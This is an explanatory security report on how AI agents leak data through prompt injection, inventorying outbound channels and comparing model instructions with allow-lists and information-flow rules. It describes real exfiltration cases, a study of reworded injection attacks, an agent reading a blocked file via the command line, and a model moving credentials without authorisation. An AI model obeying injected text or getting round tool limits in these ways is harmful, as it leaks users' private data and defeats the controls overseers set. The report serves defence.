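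Copilot is widely used and researchers have examined it closely, so they have probably found more of its flaws than of its competitors' flaws. Its record therefore does not prove that it is less safe. Cato, Varonis and Rubrik sell security products, but Microsoft fixed the specific flaws they reported, and those flaws are good evidence about where to look in other products.

They are also a reason to test a vendor's assurances. Before ReLeak, a careful customer could have read Microsoft's documentation and recorded the sandbox as closed. A better entry would be "closed, according to the vendor", followed by the date and result of a test. The company can have the agent's code try to send harmless data to a server the company controls, and see whether anything arrives. It can use the same server to check whether background software follows links in generated files, if someone keeps watching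 after the session ends. If nothing arrives, the company knows only that the methods it tried did not work.

This kind of testing now takes less work. Antipov reports that Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Both defenders and attackers can do the same.

### Leaks from the provider's own servers

A company that monitors its network may still miss data leaving through channels it has failed to list. One example is ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that the security company Radware disclosed in September 2025. Deep Research gathers material from the web and from accounts the user has connected, then writes a report. Radware's researchers sent an email with hidden instructions to a Gmail account connected to the agent. When the user asked for research on their mail, the agent put personal data from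 the mailbox into a web address and opened that address.

The agent ran on OpenAI's servers and sent the request from there. The request never crossed the customer's network, so a firewall or content inspection system at the edge of that network couldn't examine it. The chat window didn't have to display an image either. Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August.

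The tool in this case was a web browser. It belongs in the inventory as an outbound channel because requesting a page also sends information to the site's owner, though most people would list a browser as a way for the agent to get information.

ShadowLeak is a good reason to also record which machine the data leaves from for each channel. In EchoLeak, the user's browser sent the request, so the company could have logged it, although the log would have shown only a connection to Teams. In the two ReLeak attacks that used files and code, the data left from Microsoft's servers. When an agent runs on a provider's servers, often only the provider can block or log its requests. A buyer should therefore ask whether customers can limit the agent's outbound requests and see a log of them. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode offers such a limit for ChatGPT.

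### Permitted services that pass data on

EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the ReLeak image attack all succeeded because somebody put a trusted service on an allow-list without considering that the service would forward a request to anyone. Web developers have known this weakness for well over a decade as server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to make a request for them.

An allow-list usually checks only the first server a request reaches. The browser checked that Bing was on its list, but it could not check which addresses Bing would then fetch, because the content security policy does not apply to Bing's servers. Taler recommends reviewing the list for any domain that fetches addresses supplied by users, and treating each one as a possible way for data to leave.

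The mistake is easy to make because these services are harmless in most settings. A link previewer is useful, and a web page can load images from Bing with little risk if the page's developers choose the images. The risk appears when a model has read an outsider's text, has access to private data, and can write that data into an image's address. Taler similarly says that the older flaws in SearchLeak became exploitable only because Copilot would follow instructions in a search query.

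A service can leak data without forwarding it, as long as an attacker can have an account there and read what arrives. In the Superhuman leak, the email assistant could load images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, where anyone can create a form and collect the answers. A request to that domain could therefore submit stolen text to the attacker's form. File stores, survey tools and website analytics carry the same risk because thousands of unrelated customers share one domain.

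For each permitted service, whoever makes the inventory should find out whether it will fetch an address contained in the request, redirect the browser to one, or store data where an outsider can read it. If it does any of these, the inventory should list the recipient as "anyone", however reputable the service. The entry should also name the specific function the agent needs. Copilot's policy permitted all of Bing, which included image search and would have included any feature Bing added later.

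The same problem occurs in email. A company address may belong to a mailing list with outside members, or to an employee who automatically forwards mail to a private account. A help-desk system may send a copy of every message to the customer who opened the ticket. An allow-list of the company's own addresses would let the finance assistant write to any of these addresses.

### An inventory for the finance assistant

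Suppose the company has connected the finance assistant to a common online office suite. Besides reading and sending mail, the assistant can now manage the director's calendar, save and share files, open web pages, create documents and run code. It runs on an outside provider's servers, and the director reads its answers in a web browser. The table shows a possible first inventory, though the details depend on the products and how administrators have configured them.

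| Channel | Who can receive | How much can leave | Whether a person sees it | Where it leaves from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending mail | Any address | Whole files | The director, if each message needs approval; otherwise only in the Sent folder | Company's mail service |
| Mail settings | Any address, through a forwarding rule; anyone who writes in, through an automatic reply | All future mail that matches the rule; a page or so of text in a reply | Only someone who checks the settings | Company's mail service |
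| Calendar invitations | Any guest the agent adds, and outside guests already in the meeting | A long description, often with files | The director, if they open the event | Calendar service |
| Answers to invitations | Whoever sent the invitation | A short note | Rarely anyone | Calendar or mail service |
| Sharing with a named person | Any address, unless the company blocks outside sharing | Whole folders | Only someone who checks the sharing log | File service |
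| Public links | Anyone who learns the link | Whole folders | Only someone who checks the sharing log | File service |
| Saving a file | Everyone who can already open the folder | Whole files | Rarely anyone in the company | File service |
| Opening a web page | The site's owner | A few thousand characters per page, over many pages | Nobody | Provider's servers |
| Images in answers and drafts | The owner of the server in the address, or anyone if a permitted service passes requests on | A few thousand characters per image | Nobody, or the director sees a broken image | Director's browser |
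| Links in answers | The site's owner, if the director clicks | A few thousand characters per link | The director sees the link but seldom its full address | Director's browser |
| Links in generated documents | The site's owner, if software follows the link | A few thousand characters per link, over many links | Nobody | File service |
| Code sandbox | Nobody, according to the provider; any server, if the block fails | Everything the code can read | Nobody | Provider's servers |

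Requiring the director to approve each outgoing email would change only one of these twelve rows, and it might open a new channel. If the draft preview loads images from outside servers, data can leave before the director approves or rejects the message.

Calendar invitations are easy to overlook because calendars seem private. When the agent adds an outside guest to a meeting, many calendar services automatically email the guest the meeting's description. The agent doesn't call its mail tool, so a limit on that tool has no effect. The agent may not need to add a guest if the director already has a meeting with the supplier. It can paste the forecast into that meeting's description, and the supplier receives the update. An attacker can also send the director an invitation and get the agent to reply with a note containing private data.

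An agent can share a file in two ways, and the inventory needs a separate row for each. If the agent shares it with a named person, the file service usually emails that person, so the agent needs no other channel. A public link works for anyone who has it, but it is normally too long to guess, so the attacker must first learn it. The agent can send the link through a channel that carries little data, such as the address of an image. A link of about a hundred characters can then give the attacker a folder with thousands of documents, so the inventory should not dismiss any channel as too small to matter while public links are available.

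Saving a file can expose data to outsiders, even though it looks like the safest action in the table. Companies often share folders with auditors, lawyers or suppliers, who can immediately open anything the agent saves there. The person making the inventory therefore needs a list of these folders as well as a description of the tool. A well-meaning agent could leak data this way without any attack, because a folder named after a supplier is a natural place to put a document about that supplier.

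The company can close some of the channels in the table without making the assistant much less useful. The assistant probably doesn't need to change mail settings, create public links or run code it has written. The company can also turn off outside images in the chat window and in draft previews. Removing the web browser would help less than it appears to, because images and links could still carry data to an outside site. The remaining channels, above all sending mail and inviting people to meetings, are part of the assistant's work.

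The inventory also goes out of date. Faisal points out that Copilot's new abilities to display images, write files and run code each became a new way for data to leave. A provider can add such a feature on its own servers without changing the customer's software. Someone at the company should be responsible for keeping the inventory current, reading the provider's release notes, and repeating the tests whenever the assistant gains a tool or its output goes to a new program.

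## Instructing the agent or restricting the channel: what tests show

For channels the finance assistant needs, such as outgoing mail, the company can rely on the model to refuse harmful requests, or it can use software outside the model to block certain actions regardless of the model's output. Relying on the model lowers the share of attacks that succeed, and for the best recent models that share is small in some tests. A software limit can bring the share to zero, but only for the destinations or data it covers.

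### How instructions and limits work

A content instruction can be a single sentence in the agent's prompt, such as "Do not send the forecast outside the company." It reduces the chance of a leak, but no program enforces it, and a well-written email from an attacker can raise that chance again.

Developers can also mark outside text, such as an email, by putting tags around it or passing it to the model in a separate field. They then tell the model to treat it as data. This works only if the model gives the mark more weight than the text, but Ye and colleagues found that models sometimes rely on the text's style instead.

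Training can teach a model to rank instructions by their source, an approach known as an instruction hierarchy. The developer's standing instructions come first, the user's request comes next, and text returned by a tool has no authority. SecAlign, a defence published in 2025, trains a model on pairs of answers to the same injected text, teaching it to favour the answer that ignores the injected instruction over the one that obeys it. Like prompting, training changes what the model tends to do but can't guarantee that it will ignore every injected instruction.

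A channel restriction acts later, once the model has written a tool call. If the finance assistant's mail tool has an allow-list, a short program blocks any call to an address that is not on it. An attacker can't get past this check with persuasive text, because the program never interprets the text.

The program can't make exceptions, even for good reasons. It will block a message to the director's new lawyer until someone adds the lawyer to the list. An instruction is more flexible, since a model told to be careful with unpublished results can apply that to a situation nobody foresaw. This flexibility is the main practical argument for instructions, but attackers exploit it.

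### A test of both defences against the same leak

In *The Framing Gap* (August 2026), Rahman and Kim compared several defences in a small artificial setting. They gave an agent a made-up secret and a policy that allowed it to send the secret only to one trusted server and forbade it to reveal the secret to the user. They then asked the agent to summarise a web page. The tools were mock-ups that only recorded what the agent tried to send, so nothing left the computer.

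Each trial used a clean version of the page and a version containing an attacker's instructions. To exclude leaks that would have happened without an attack, an attack counted as successful only if the agent kept the secret after reading the clean page and leaked it after reading the other. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and four open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters. All are far behind the models companies can buy in late 2026, so the exact rates matter less than the differences between defences.

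Rahman and Kim tested ten kinds of openly worded attack. GPT-4o resisted all of them in 200 trials, while GPT-4o mini leaked in 10% of trials and Llama 3.1 8B in 19.5%. The researchers then kept the leak the same but changed how the page described it, so that sending the secret looked like a routine technical step or the attacker's server looked like the trusted one. GPT-4o leaked in 40% of these trials, and in every trial with the two most effective wordings. The reworded attacks also worked much better than the open ones on four of the other five models. The exception, Mistral 7B, leaked at about the same rate either way (26% and 27.5%).

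The confidentiality policy made little difference. In a separate run on GPT-4o, reworded attacks succeeded 31.9% of the time with the policy and 38.1% without it. That gap could easily be chance, since two runs of an identical set-up had given 31.9% and 40%. The openly worded attacks failed with or without the policy. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model took the attacker's text as part of its task and never treated the step as a disclosure that the policy might forbid, so the attacks had no refusal to overcome.

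GPT-4o's caution depended more on the attacker's wording. When the page described the secret as a credential, such as a password, the model did not leak it in any of 20 trials, but it did leak the secret under other descriptions in the same surrounding text. This caution is a weak defence because the attacker chooses the description.

A more detailed policy did better, but its protection depended on a catch-all phrase. The researchers listed the specific things the agent must not do with the secret and added that it must not transmit the secret "in any form". No attack succeeded in 120 trials. When they removed the catch-all phrase and kept the list, attacks succeeded in 48.8% of 80 trials. That rate is higher than with the original policy, but with so few trials it is poor evidence that a list does harm.

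The broad phrase didn't block any legitimate work in this test because the agent had no reason to send the secret anywhere while summarising a page. The finance director's forecast is different. The board and the auditors need it, so the director can't forbid the assistant to send it in any form. Once the instruction includes exceptions, an attacker can try to make a request look like one of them.

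The table shows how often reworded attacks succeeded under each defence. Rahman and Kim ran the Llama tests with different software, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable.

| Defence | Model | Reworded attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No confidentiality policy | GPT-4o | 38.1% |
| Policy against disclosing the secret | GPT-4o | 31.9% |
| Policy listing forbidden actions | GPT-4o | 48.8% |
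| The same list, with "in any form" | GPT-4o | 0% |
| None beyond the basic policy | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% |
| Web page marked as untrusted | Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% |
| SecAlign training | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% |
| Planner/reader split | Llama 3.1 8B | 0% |
| Destination allow-list | Any | 0%, by definition |

Neither marking nor training closed the gap. Each Llama rate comes from a single run, so the table does not show that marking made the model worse. To check that they had installed SecAlign properly, Rahman and Kim also tried a standard injection it was designed to stop. The untrained model obeyed it in all 20 trials and the trained model in none. SecAlign therefore worked against the kind of attack the model was trained to resist, but that resistance did not carry over to an agent with tools and a secret.

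The planner/reader split divides the agent into two parts that run separately. The planner knows the secret and decides which tools to call, but never sees the web page. The reader summarises the page without access to the secret, so an attacker who controls the page can influence only the part that has no secret to leak. No reworded attack succeeded in 80 trials, although the paper mentions one slip by the planner in 100 runs. The agent produced an adequate summary in nine of ten runs on clean pages. Summarising is a favourable case for this design, because the planner can decide what to do without knowing what the page contains.

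The researchers also tested GPT-4o mini as a detector, asking it only to judge whether a page contained an instruction to disclose or transmit a secret. It flagged all 80 of the reworded pages and none of the clean ones, even though the same model had leaked the secret in 62.5% of trials with reworded pages while carrying out a task. The detector's prompt described the kinds of behaviour to look for, so its perfect score is an upper limit. Rahman and Kim did not test pages written to fool the detector, and EchoLeak got past Microsoft's injection classifier with an email that read like an ordinary request.

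### Why the allow-list scored zero

The allow-list's score of zero follows from the test's definitions. A tool call counted as a leak if it carried the secret to any server except the trusted one, and the allow-list refused all calls to other servers. No call could therefore count as a leak, regardless of what the attacker wrote or what the model did. Rahman and Kim themselves describe the zero as true by construction.

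An allow-list blocks a call to an unlisted destination even if the attacker rewords the request or encodes the secret, because it examines only the destination. A filter that looked for the secret in outgoing text failed when the model disguised the secret with a simple code. But the zero result is no evidence about whether a real company can write a good list, because the test had only one trusted server and the attacker did not control it. Copilot's allow-list also worked as written, yet EchoLeak got data out through a permitted service that passed it on.

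The agent in the test also made only one decision. A real agent receives an error message when software blocks a call, and may then look for another tool or divide the secret among several messages. An allow-list on the mail tool would block every message to a forbidden address, but it would not stop the agent from saving the file in a folder that an outsider can open. A test with one step and one channel cannot measure how often such workarounds would happen, or how much legitimate work an allow-list would block over a month of real mail.

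Recent models may be more likely to look for a way around a refusal. According to the security company NeuralTrust, OpenAI reported in its June 2026 safety report on GPT-5.6 that the largest version, Sol, took actions users had not authorised more often than GPT-5.5 did. These included moving credentials. OpenAI attributes the change to greater persistence, which is otherwise useful in an agent. The inventory of channels therefore matters even if a company strictly limits recipients.

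Rahman and Kim also tried some of their reworded attacks on ChatGPT itself. They used their own account and a made-up secret, and asked ChatGPT to summarise web pages they had prepared. It never revealed the secret in 48 valid trials, though GPT-4o had leaked in up to 100% of trials with the same attacks when the researchers used it directly. ChatGPT may run a different model, filter web pages, use a detector or have a stricter prompt, and the researchers could not tell from the experiment which of these explained the difference. They did not connect ChatGPT to a mailbox or any other account, so they tested only whether it would repeat the secret in its answer, which is easier to prevent than a leak through a tool. Zero leaks in 48 trials is also statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 7.4% for this kind of leak.

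### How well recent models resist injection

The strongest argument for relying on the model comes from models newer than those tested in *The Framing Gap*. Developers now publish prompt injection test results in system cards, the safety reports released with new models. These results vary widely with the agent's task and the number of attack attempts.

VentureBeat reported the results of attack tests on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attacks succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

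Coding results have continued to improve among Anthropic's strongest models. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm that summarised the system card for Claude Fable 5 in June, adaptive attacks on coding agents had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing what failed, and this one had 200 attempts in each scenario. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security testing company. On Anthropic's own tests of coding and screen use, Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and an earlier preview of Mythos.

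OpenAI's published results are also good, but less so for indirect injections, which reach an agent through content it reads, such as a stranger's email. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections, in which the attacker writes to the model, but 97.13% of indirect ones. The failure rate for indirect injections was therefore 2.87%, nearly 300 times the rate for direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the earlier GPT-5.6 models.

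For GPT-5.6 Sol, NeuralTrust gives a robustness score of 1.000 against attacks that arrived through connectors, which link a model to accounts such as a mailbox. The score was 0.910 when attacks arrived through function calling, the general method developers use to give a model tools. A company that uses a ready-made mail connector may therefore see better results than one that builds its own mail tool. Even a model with a perfect score may fail against new attacks written for a particular target, because OpenAI, when it released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, described its test as using "known" attacks placed in the output of tools.

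These scores can't be used to rank the two companies, because Anthropic's adaptive attackers had many attempts, OpenAI's test used a collection of existing attacks, and the agents had different tools. Both companies released newer models in November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026; OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026), so a buyer should look up the injection results for the exact model they are considering.

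The scores also don't measure leaks by email. A suitable test for the finance assistant would give the agent a full mailbox, confidential files and permission to send, and would let the attacker keep writing to it. A coding agent scored 0.41% and a screen-operating agent 57.1%, and there is no good reason to assume that a mail agent would score close to either.

The scores are still a reason to choose a model carefully. All else being equal, an agent that resists 97% of attacks will leak much less often than one that resists 60%. Instructions also help prevent mistakes that no attacker caused, as the sign-off rule did in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test.

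### What repeated attempts do to a small failure rate

A low failure rate for one attempt can become a high one for a persistent attacker. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance that k of them all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The table applies this formula to four rates. The last of them is the 2.87% failure rate of GPT-6 Sol on indirect injection.

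| Chance per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 693 |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% | 139 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% | 69 |
| 2.87% | 25.3% | 94.6% | Over 99.9% | 24 |

If each attempt has a small probability p of succeeding, an attacker needs about 0.7/p attempts for an even chance of success. Halving p therefore doubles the number of attempts needed, which helps more when each attempt costs money or risks discovery than when it only requires sending another email.

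The formula can overstate the danger, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Given the 17.8% rate for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, the formula predicts that attackers would reach 78.6% after about eight attempts and practically 100% after 200. In the test, they needed 200 attempts to reach 78.6%, probably because attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. In the extreme case of an agent that always failed on one task in five and never on the rest, the failure rate would be 20% after one attempt and still 20% after a thousand.

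The formula can also understate the danger, because an attacker can switch to a different attack after one fails. Rahman and Kim wrote five versions of one effective attack and tested each ten times on GPT-4o. The versions worked 52% of the time on average. They calculated that an attacker who tried two different versions would have an 82% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tried three would have a 96% chance. The formula gives 77% and 89%.

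The averages hide large differences between versions of the attack. The published figures are consistent with a set of five versions in which two always worked, one worked 60% of the time and two never worked. In that case, an attacker who picked one version at random and sent it three times would succeed only about 59% of the time, because repeating a version that never works doesn't help. Sending three different versions would succeed far more often. A defender who estimates risk by running one attack repeatedly will miss the added risk from an attacker who varies the version.

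Inventing an effective attack was harder than rewording one. Rahman and Kim wrote 13 new pretexts, and none worked in 130 trials. When they changed only a detail of a working attack, success rates reached 60%. So a model may resist most of what an amateur writes and still be vulnerable to a copy of someone else's successful attack. The researchers wrote these attacks by hand and did not test how quickly software could find new ones.

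Buyers also need to know what a published percentage measures. If the 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 is the success rate of a single attempt, 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model is far more resistant to attack. A buyer should ask the developer for both rates.

A result of zero can also mislead, since a short test can easily miss a rare failure. None of the 720 attempts in the Trajectory Labs test of Claude coding agents succeeded. The method that gives an upper limit of 7.4% for ChatGPT's 48 trials gives about 0.5% here, and at that rate an attacker would need about 140 attempts for an even chance of success. The true limit may be higher, because the 720 attempts came from only 72 scenarios and so were not fully independent. In a note in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026),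 OpenAI similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its own tests of model behaviour "does not establish reliability across settings".

An attacker can also spread the attempts over many targets. If 1,000 companies use agents that fail 2.87% of the time, and each receives one malicious email, the expected number of leaks is about 29, whether or not the attempts are independent. The attacker could therefore count on regular leaks even though each company might consider its own risk acceptable.

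With an allow-list, the chance that an agent sends data to an unlisted address is zero, however many times an attacker tries. If the list has a gap, such as a permitted service that forwards data, an attacker who finds it can use it whenever the model follows their instructions. A company can test for such a gap and close it permanently, but it cannot do the same for a model that fails on one email in 35, because nobody knows in advance which email that will be.

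### Plausible requests from permitted correspondents

The tests above mostly concern agents that follow hidden or misplaced instructions, but an ordinary, dishonest request can also mislead an agent. *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June on an experiment in which Varonis phished an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and got it to give up user data. According to the article's summary, AI agents are as naive as people.

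Deceiving one agent once shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work. Varonis also sells data security, so it has a commercial interest in the result. But the result agrees with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's larger tests of forged approvals.

Neither an instruction nor an allow-list works well against an attacker who writes from the supplier's hijacked account and claims that the director has agreed to share the forecast. If the assistant's prompt forbids sending confidential files without the director's approval, a model that believes the claim can send the file while trying to obey the instruction. A stricter instruction to accept approval only from the director helps if the model can tell who is giving it, but not if the model accepts a message forged in the director's name, as happened in the tests.

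The allow-list does not stop a reply to this supplier, because the supplier's address is on it. In *The Framing Gap*, the attacker's server was never a permitted destination, so the allow-list's result of zero does not apply to this case. An allow-list still makes the attack harder, because the attacker must take over the account of someone the company already writes to instead of just creating a new address.

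A planner/reader split protects the assistant in some tasks. If the director asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the plan doesn't include sending anything, and the request in the supplier's email cannot change that. But if the director asks the assistant to answer the supplier, the assistant has to use the email's contents to decide what to write. The company then needs a rule about which files can go into the answer. Without one, the attacker's request can still affect which files the assistant sends.

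The company therefore needs a control that does not depend on whether the email is true. It can ask the director to confirm the request in a separate window that the supplier cannot write to. It can also block the forecast from being sent to any supplier, so that the control only has to check which file is being sent. A model's judgement remains useful for the many requests that no rule covers, such as an innocent question about payment dates, where the risk is that the reply tells the supplier more than necessary.

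### Official views on whether injection can be solved

Security bodies mostly advise companies to plan for the model to fail. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. His prediction is based on how language models work, and a new architecture could prove it wrong. Even then, the advice to cut an agent's privileges while it handles outside text would be sensible for the agents companies use now.

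OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, takes a similar position in its 2026 list for applications built on language models. Rahman and Kim quote its aim of building systems so that "when the model is fooled—and it will be—nothing important breaks". Prompt injection remains first on the list, and the disclosure of sensitive information has moved up to second. The ranking reflects OWASP's judgement about which risks deserve attention and does not measure how often agents leak data.

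The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in Willison (2025), put the case more strongly: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." The low attack rates of 2026 do not refute this if "secure" means that an attacker cannot succeed, but they do suggest that developers have made some progress. Whether that progress is enough for a company depends on how much harm a single leak would do. A company might accept a one-in-a-thousand failure rate for an agent that books meeting rooms, but not for one that holds an unpublished forecast.

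OpenAI has reached a similar conclusion from its own experience. According to the security company Penligent's summary of guidance that OpenAI published in March 2026, the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible lies. OpenAI mainly aims to limit what an attacker can achieve when the manipulation works, and does not expect to recognise every malicious input. Lang (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* that attacks succeeded half the time before OpenAI's fixes, which included a defence called Safe Url.

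Anthropic still relies more on the model and the checks around it, and the best evidence for this approach is its low attack rates for coding agents. OpenAI could make a similar case with the 97.13% score for GPT-6 Sol, but it advises customers to prepare for successful manipulation. This advice is more credible because OpenAI sells agents that read email and browse the web, and would gain from telling customers that training had solved the problem.

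## Limiting who can receive what

Since no developer can guarantee that a model will resist injection, a company has to decide in advance where the finance assistant may send information. The strictest limit removes the assistant's ability to send mail, and the loosest lets it write to anyone the director names. These limits restrict who receives a message but not what it contains, so the assistant could still send the forecast to a supplier it is allowed to email. Preventing that requires rules attached to the data that restrict who may receive it.

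### From no sending to sending on request

The table lists six limits, from strictest to loosest.

| Limit | Work it still permits | Leak it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No send tool | Searching, sorting and summarising mail | Channels other than mail, such as images in answers |
| Drafts only | Writing messages for the director to send | The director sends a bad draft without checking it, or the preview loads an outside image |
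| Internal recipients | Reports and questions to colleagues | Groups with outside members, and colleagues who forward their mail automatically |
| Fixed allow-list | Routine mail to known suppliers, auditors and lawyers | Anyone who controls a listed account, including a hijacked one |
| Replies within a thread | Answering anyone who writes in | An attacker writes first and receives the reply |
| Recipients named by the user | Writing to any new contact at the director's request | The address comes from text that the director pasted or the agent looked up |

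Taking the send tool away works better than telling the agent not to use it. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a tool server (software that carries out an agent's tool calls) for the email service Proton Mail. In its middle setting, the server lets the agent file, label and draft mail but doesn't offer it any of the five tools that send. Nylas, a company that sells email software to developers, estimates without giving data that 80% of useful work by email agents needs no send tool. That is plausible for an assistant whose user reads the drafts anyway, but not for a customer service agent that mostly replies to strangers.

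A fixed allow-list suits an agent with a narrow job. According to Nylas, most internal agents write to fewer than 20 addresses. A finance director writes to far more people, and each refused message pressures the administrator to permit whole domains instead of single addresses. Permitting a whole domain is reasonable for a large supplier that has its own, but if a small supplier uses Gmail, permitting its domain lets the agent write to anyone with a Gmail account.

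Limiting the agent to replies needs no list, but it gives little protection when the attacker is the person who wrote in. Under a related rule, Considus's server permits any address that has appeared in a message's From, To, Cc or Reply-To field, and refuses addresses that appeared only in the text or in an attachment. This stops the agent from forwarding mail to a third address just because the text of an email tells it to. But the sender controls the header fields, so an attacker can get an address permitted by sending an email with the address in one of them. A tighter version would permit replies only to people the director has already written to, as shown by the director's own sent mail.

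Letting the user name the recipients is the most flexible limit, but the software must distinguish what the user typed from what the user pasted. If the director pastes a supplier's email into the chat, the addresses in it arrive as part of the director's message. Anthropic had a similar problem with the web tool in its Claude chat app, which was supposed to open only addresses that the user had entered or a search had returned. In July 2026, Willison described Ayush Paul's discovery that the tool also followed links in pages it had already opened. The owner of a malicious site could therefore offer many links and learn private details from the ones Claude chose. Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer this way before Anthropic fixed the flaw.

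A company can set different limits for different kinds of email. The finance assistant could send freely to individual colleagues, reply to known suppliers but without attachments, and draft all other emails without sending them.

### Where to enforce the limit

The limit must be enforced by software that the agent cannot change or bypass. A weaker check in Considus stops its server from sending a message unless the agent sets a flag confirming that the user has seen it. Considus calls this "a speed bump and not a wall", because an agent under prompt injection could set the flag even if the user had not seen the message. By contrast, Considus keeps its list of extra permitted recipients in a settings file that the agent cannot reach.

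A limit on one tool also fails if another tool can do the same job. Google's coding agent Antigravity had file-reading tools that blocked access to certain files. In a demonstration that Willison discussed in November 2025, the model hit this block and then read the file through the command line. An office agent could get around a limit on its mail tool in the same way if its code sandbox could log in to the mail server.

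The tool server and the mail server can enforce different rules, so a company should use both. The tool server handles every call, so it can record what the director asked for and which files the assistant has opened. The mail server receives the finished message, so it can check the actual recipients, whichever tool produced it. That check could have caught the recipient that the malicious Postmark package added. The company should also give the assistant its own login, so that the mail server can apply a stricter limit to the assistant's messages than to the director's.

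### Blind copies, forwarding rules and remote images

Software must apply the same limit to the To, Cc and Bcc fields, because mail can reach an outsider through any of them. Nylas advises this, although its sample code checks only the To field. The software should also check calendar guests and anyone the agent shares files with, because calendar and file-sharing services send their own emails.

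Forwarding rules need a separate limit because the agent creates them through the mailbox settings, not the mail tool. An administrator can deny the agent permission to change those settings, and can also block automatic forwarding to outside addresses for the whole company. The company-wide block also protects staff whose accounts an intruder has taken over.

Even a message to the director can leak data if it contains a remote image. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw of this kind in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work. The agent could email the user's own inbox without approval, and a remote image in the email could leak data as soon as the user opened the message. The data could include a download link that worked without a login, which gave the attacker the whole file. Limiting recipients does not prevent this, because the email goes to a permitted recipient. The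 mail server can remove remote images from everything the agent sends, or convert its messages to plain text. Plain text can still contain a link, but someone has to click it.

### How allow-lists fail

An allow-list blocks a look-alike domain, such as one with a digit 1 in place of a letter l, if the software compares whole addresses. Looser matching, such as checking only whether the address contains the supplier's name, can let the look-alike through. The protection also fails if somebody adds the look-alike to the list, so the administrator should copy new entries from a contract or the supplier database, never from the email containing the request.

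If a company address is a group with outside members, the mail server can expand the group and check each member, but it cannot detect where a member's private account forwards the mail. A simpler rule is to let the agent write only to individuals and to a few groups that admit no outsiders.

Allowlist entries also go out of date. In September 2025, researchers at Noma Security got customer data out of Salesforce's agent through an image from a permitted domain. According to Willison, Salesforce had let the domain's registration expire without taking it off the list, so the researchers registered it. Likewise, when a former supplier's email domain lapses, its next owner can receive mail at every address the supplier used. Somebody should review the list regularly and remove former suppliers.

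Another weakness is permitted services where anyone can open an account, such as Google Forms in the Superhuman leak. Antigravity's default list of permitted sites included webhook.site, which lets anyone collect and inspect incoming web requests. Most administrators would recognise that as a mistake, but the Claude Cowork leak of January 2026 was harder to foresee because the permitted service belonged to the agent's own developer.

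Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday office tasks, runs code in a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software. The virtual machine blocks connections to almost all outside domains, but Anthropic's own programming interface was an exception. Two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which shows how hidden instructions in a document could get the agent to upload a user's file to that interface under the attacker's account, without anyone having to approve it. The file in the demonstration was a loan estimate with financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

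The list limited which company could receive the file, but not which of that company's customers. A better control would also limit the account. For example, software outside the virtual machine could attach the user's own credentials to each request and reject any other credentials. Using a stronger model would not have been enough. PromptArmor ran the main demonstration on Claude Haiku, a small model, but also got Claude Opus 4.5 to leak customer records in a different scenario.

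Researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same weakness in the Claude chat app before Cowork existed, and PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged it but didn't fix it. Apostol (2026) writes in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that after the Cowork report, Anthropic was preparing an update to the virtual machine.

### Rules that follow the data

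Even a perfect allow-list cannot stop the assistant from sending the forecast to a listed supplier. Information-flow control can, because it also checks what the message contains. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels: who may read it, and whether it comes from a trusted source or from somewhere an attacker could write. A company can then enforce two rules:

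- The reader rule: a message may go only to people entitled to read every source it draws on.
- The trust rule: untrusted text may not choose the recipient.

Suppose a message draws on n sources, and S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ are the sets of people who may read each one. If R is the set of recipients, the reader rule requires

R ⊆ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ.

Each added source can only shrink the set of permitted recipients.

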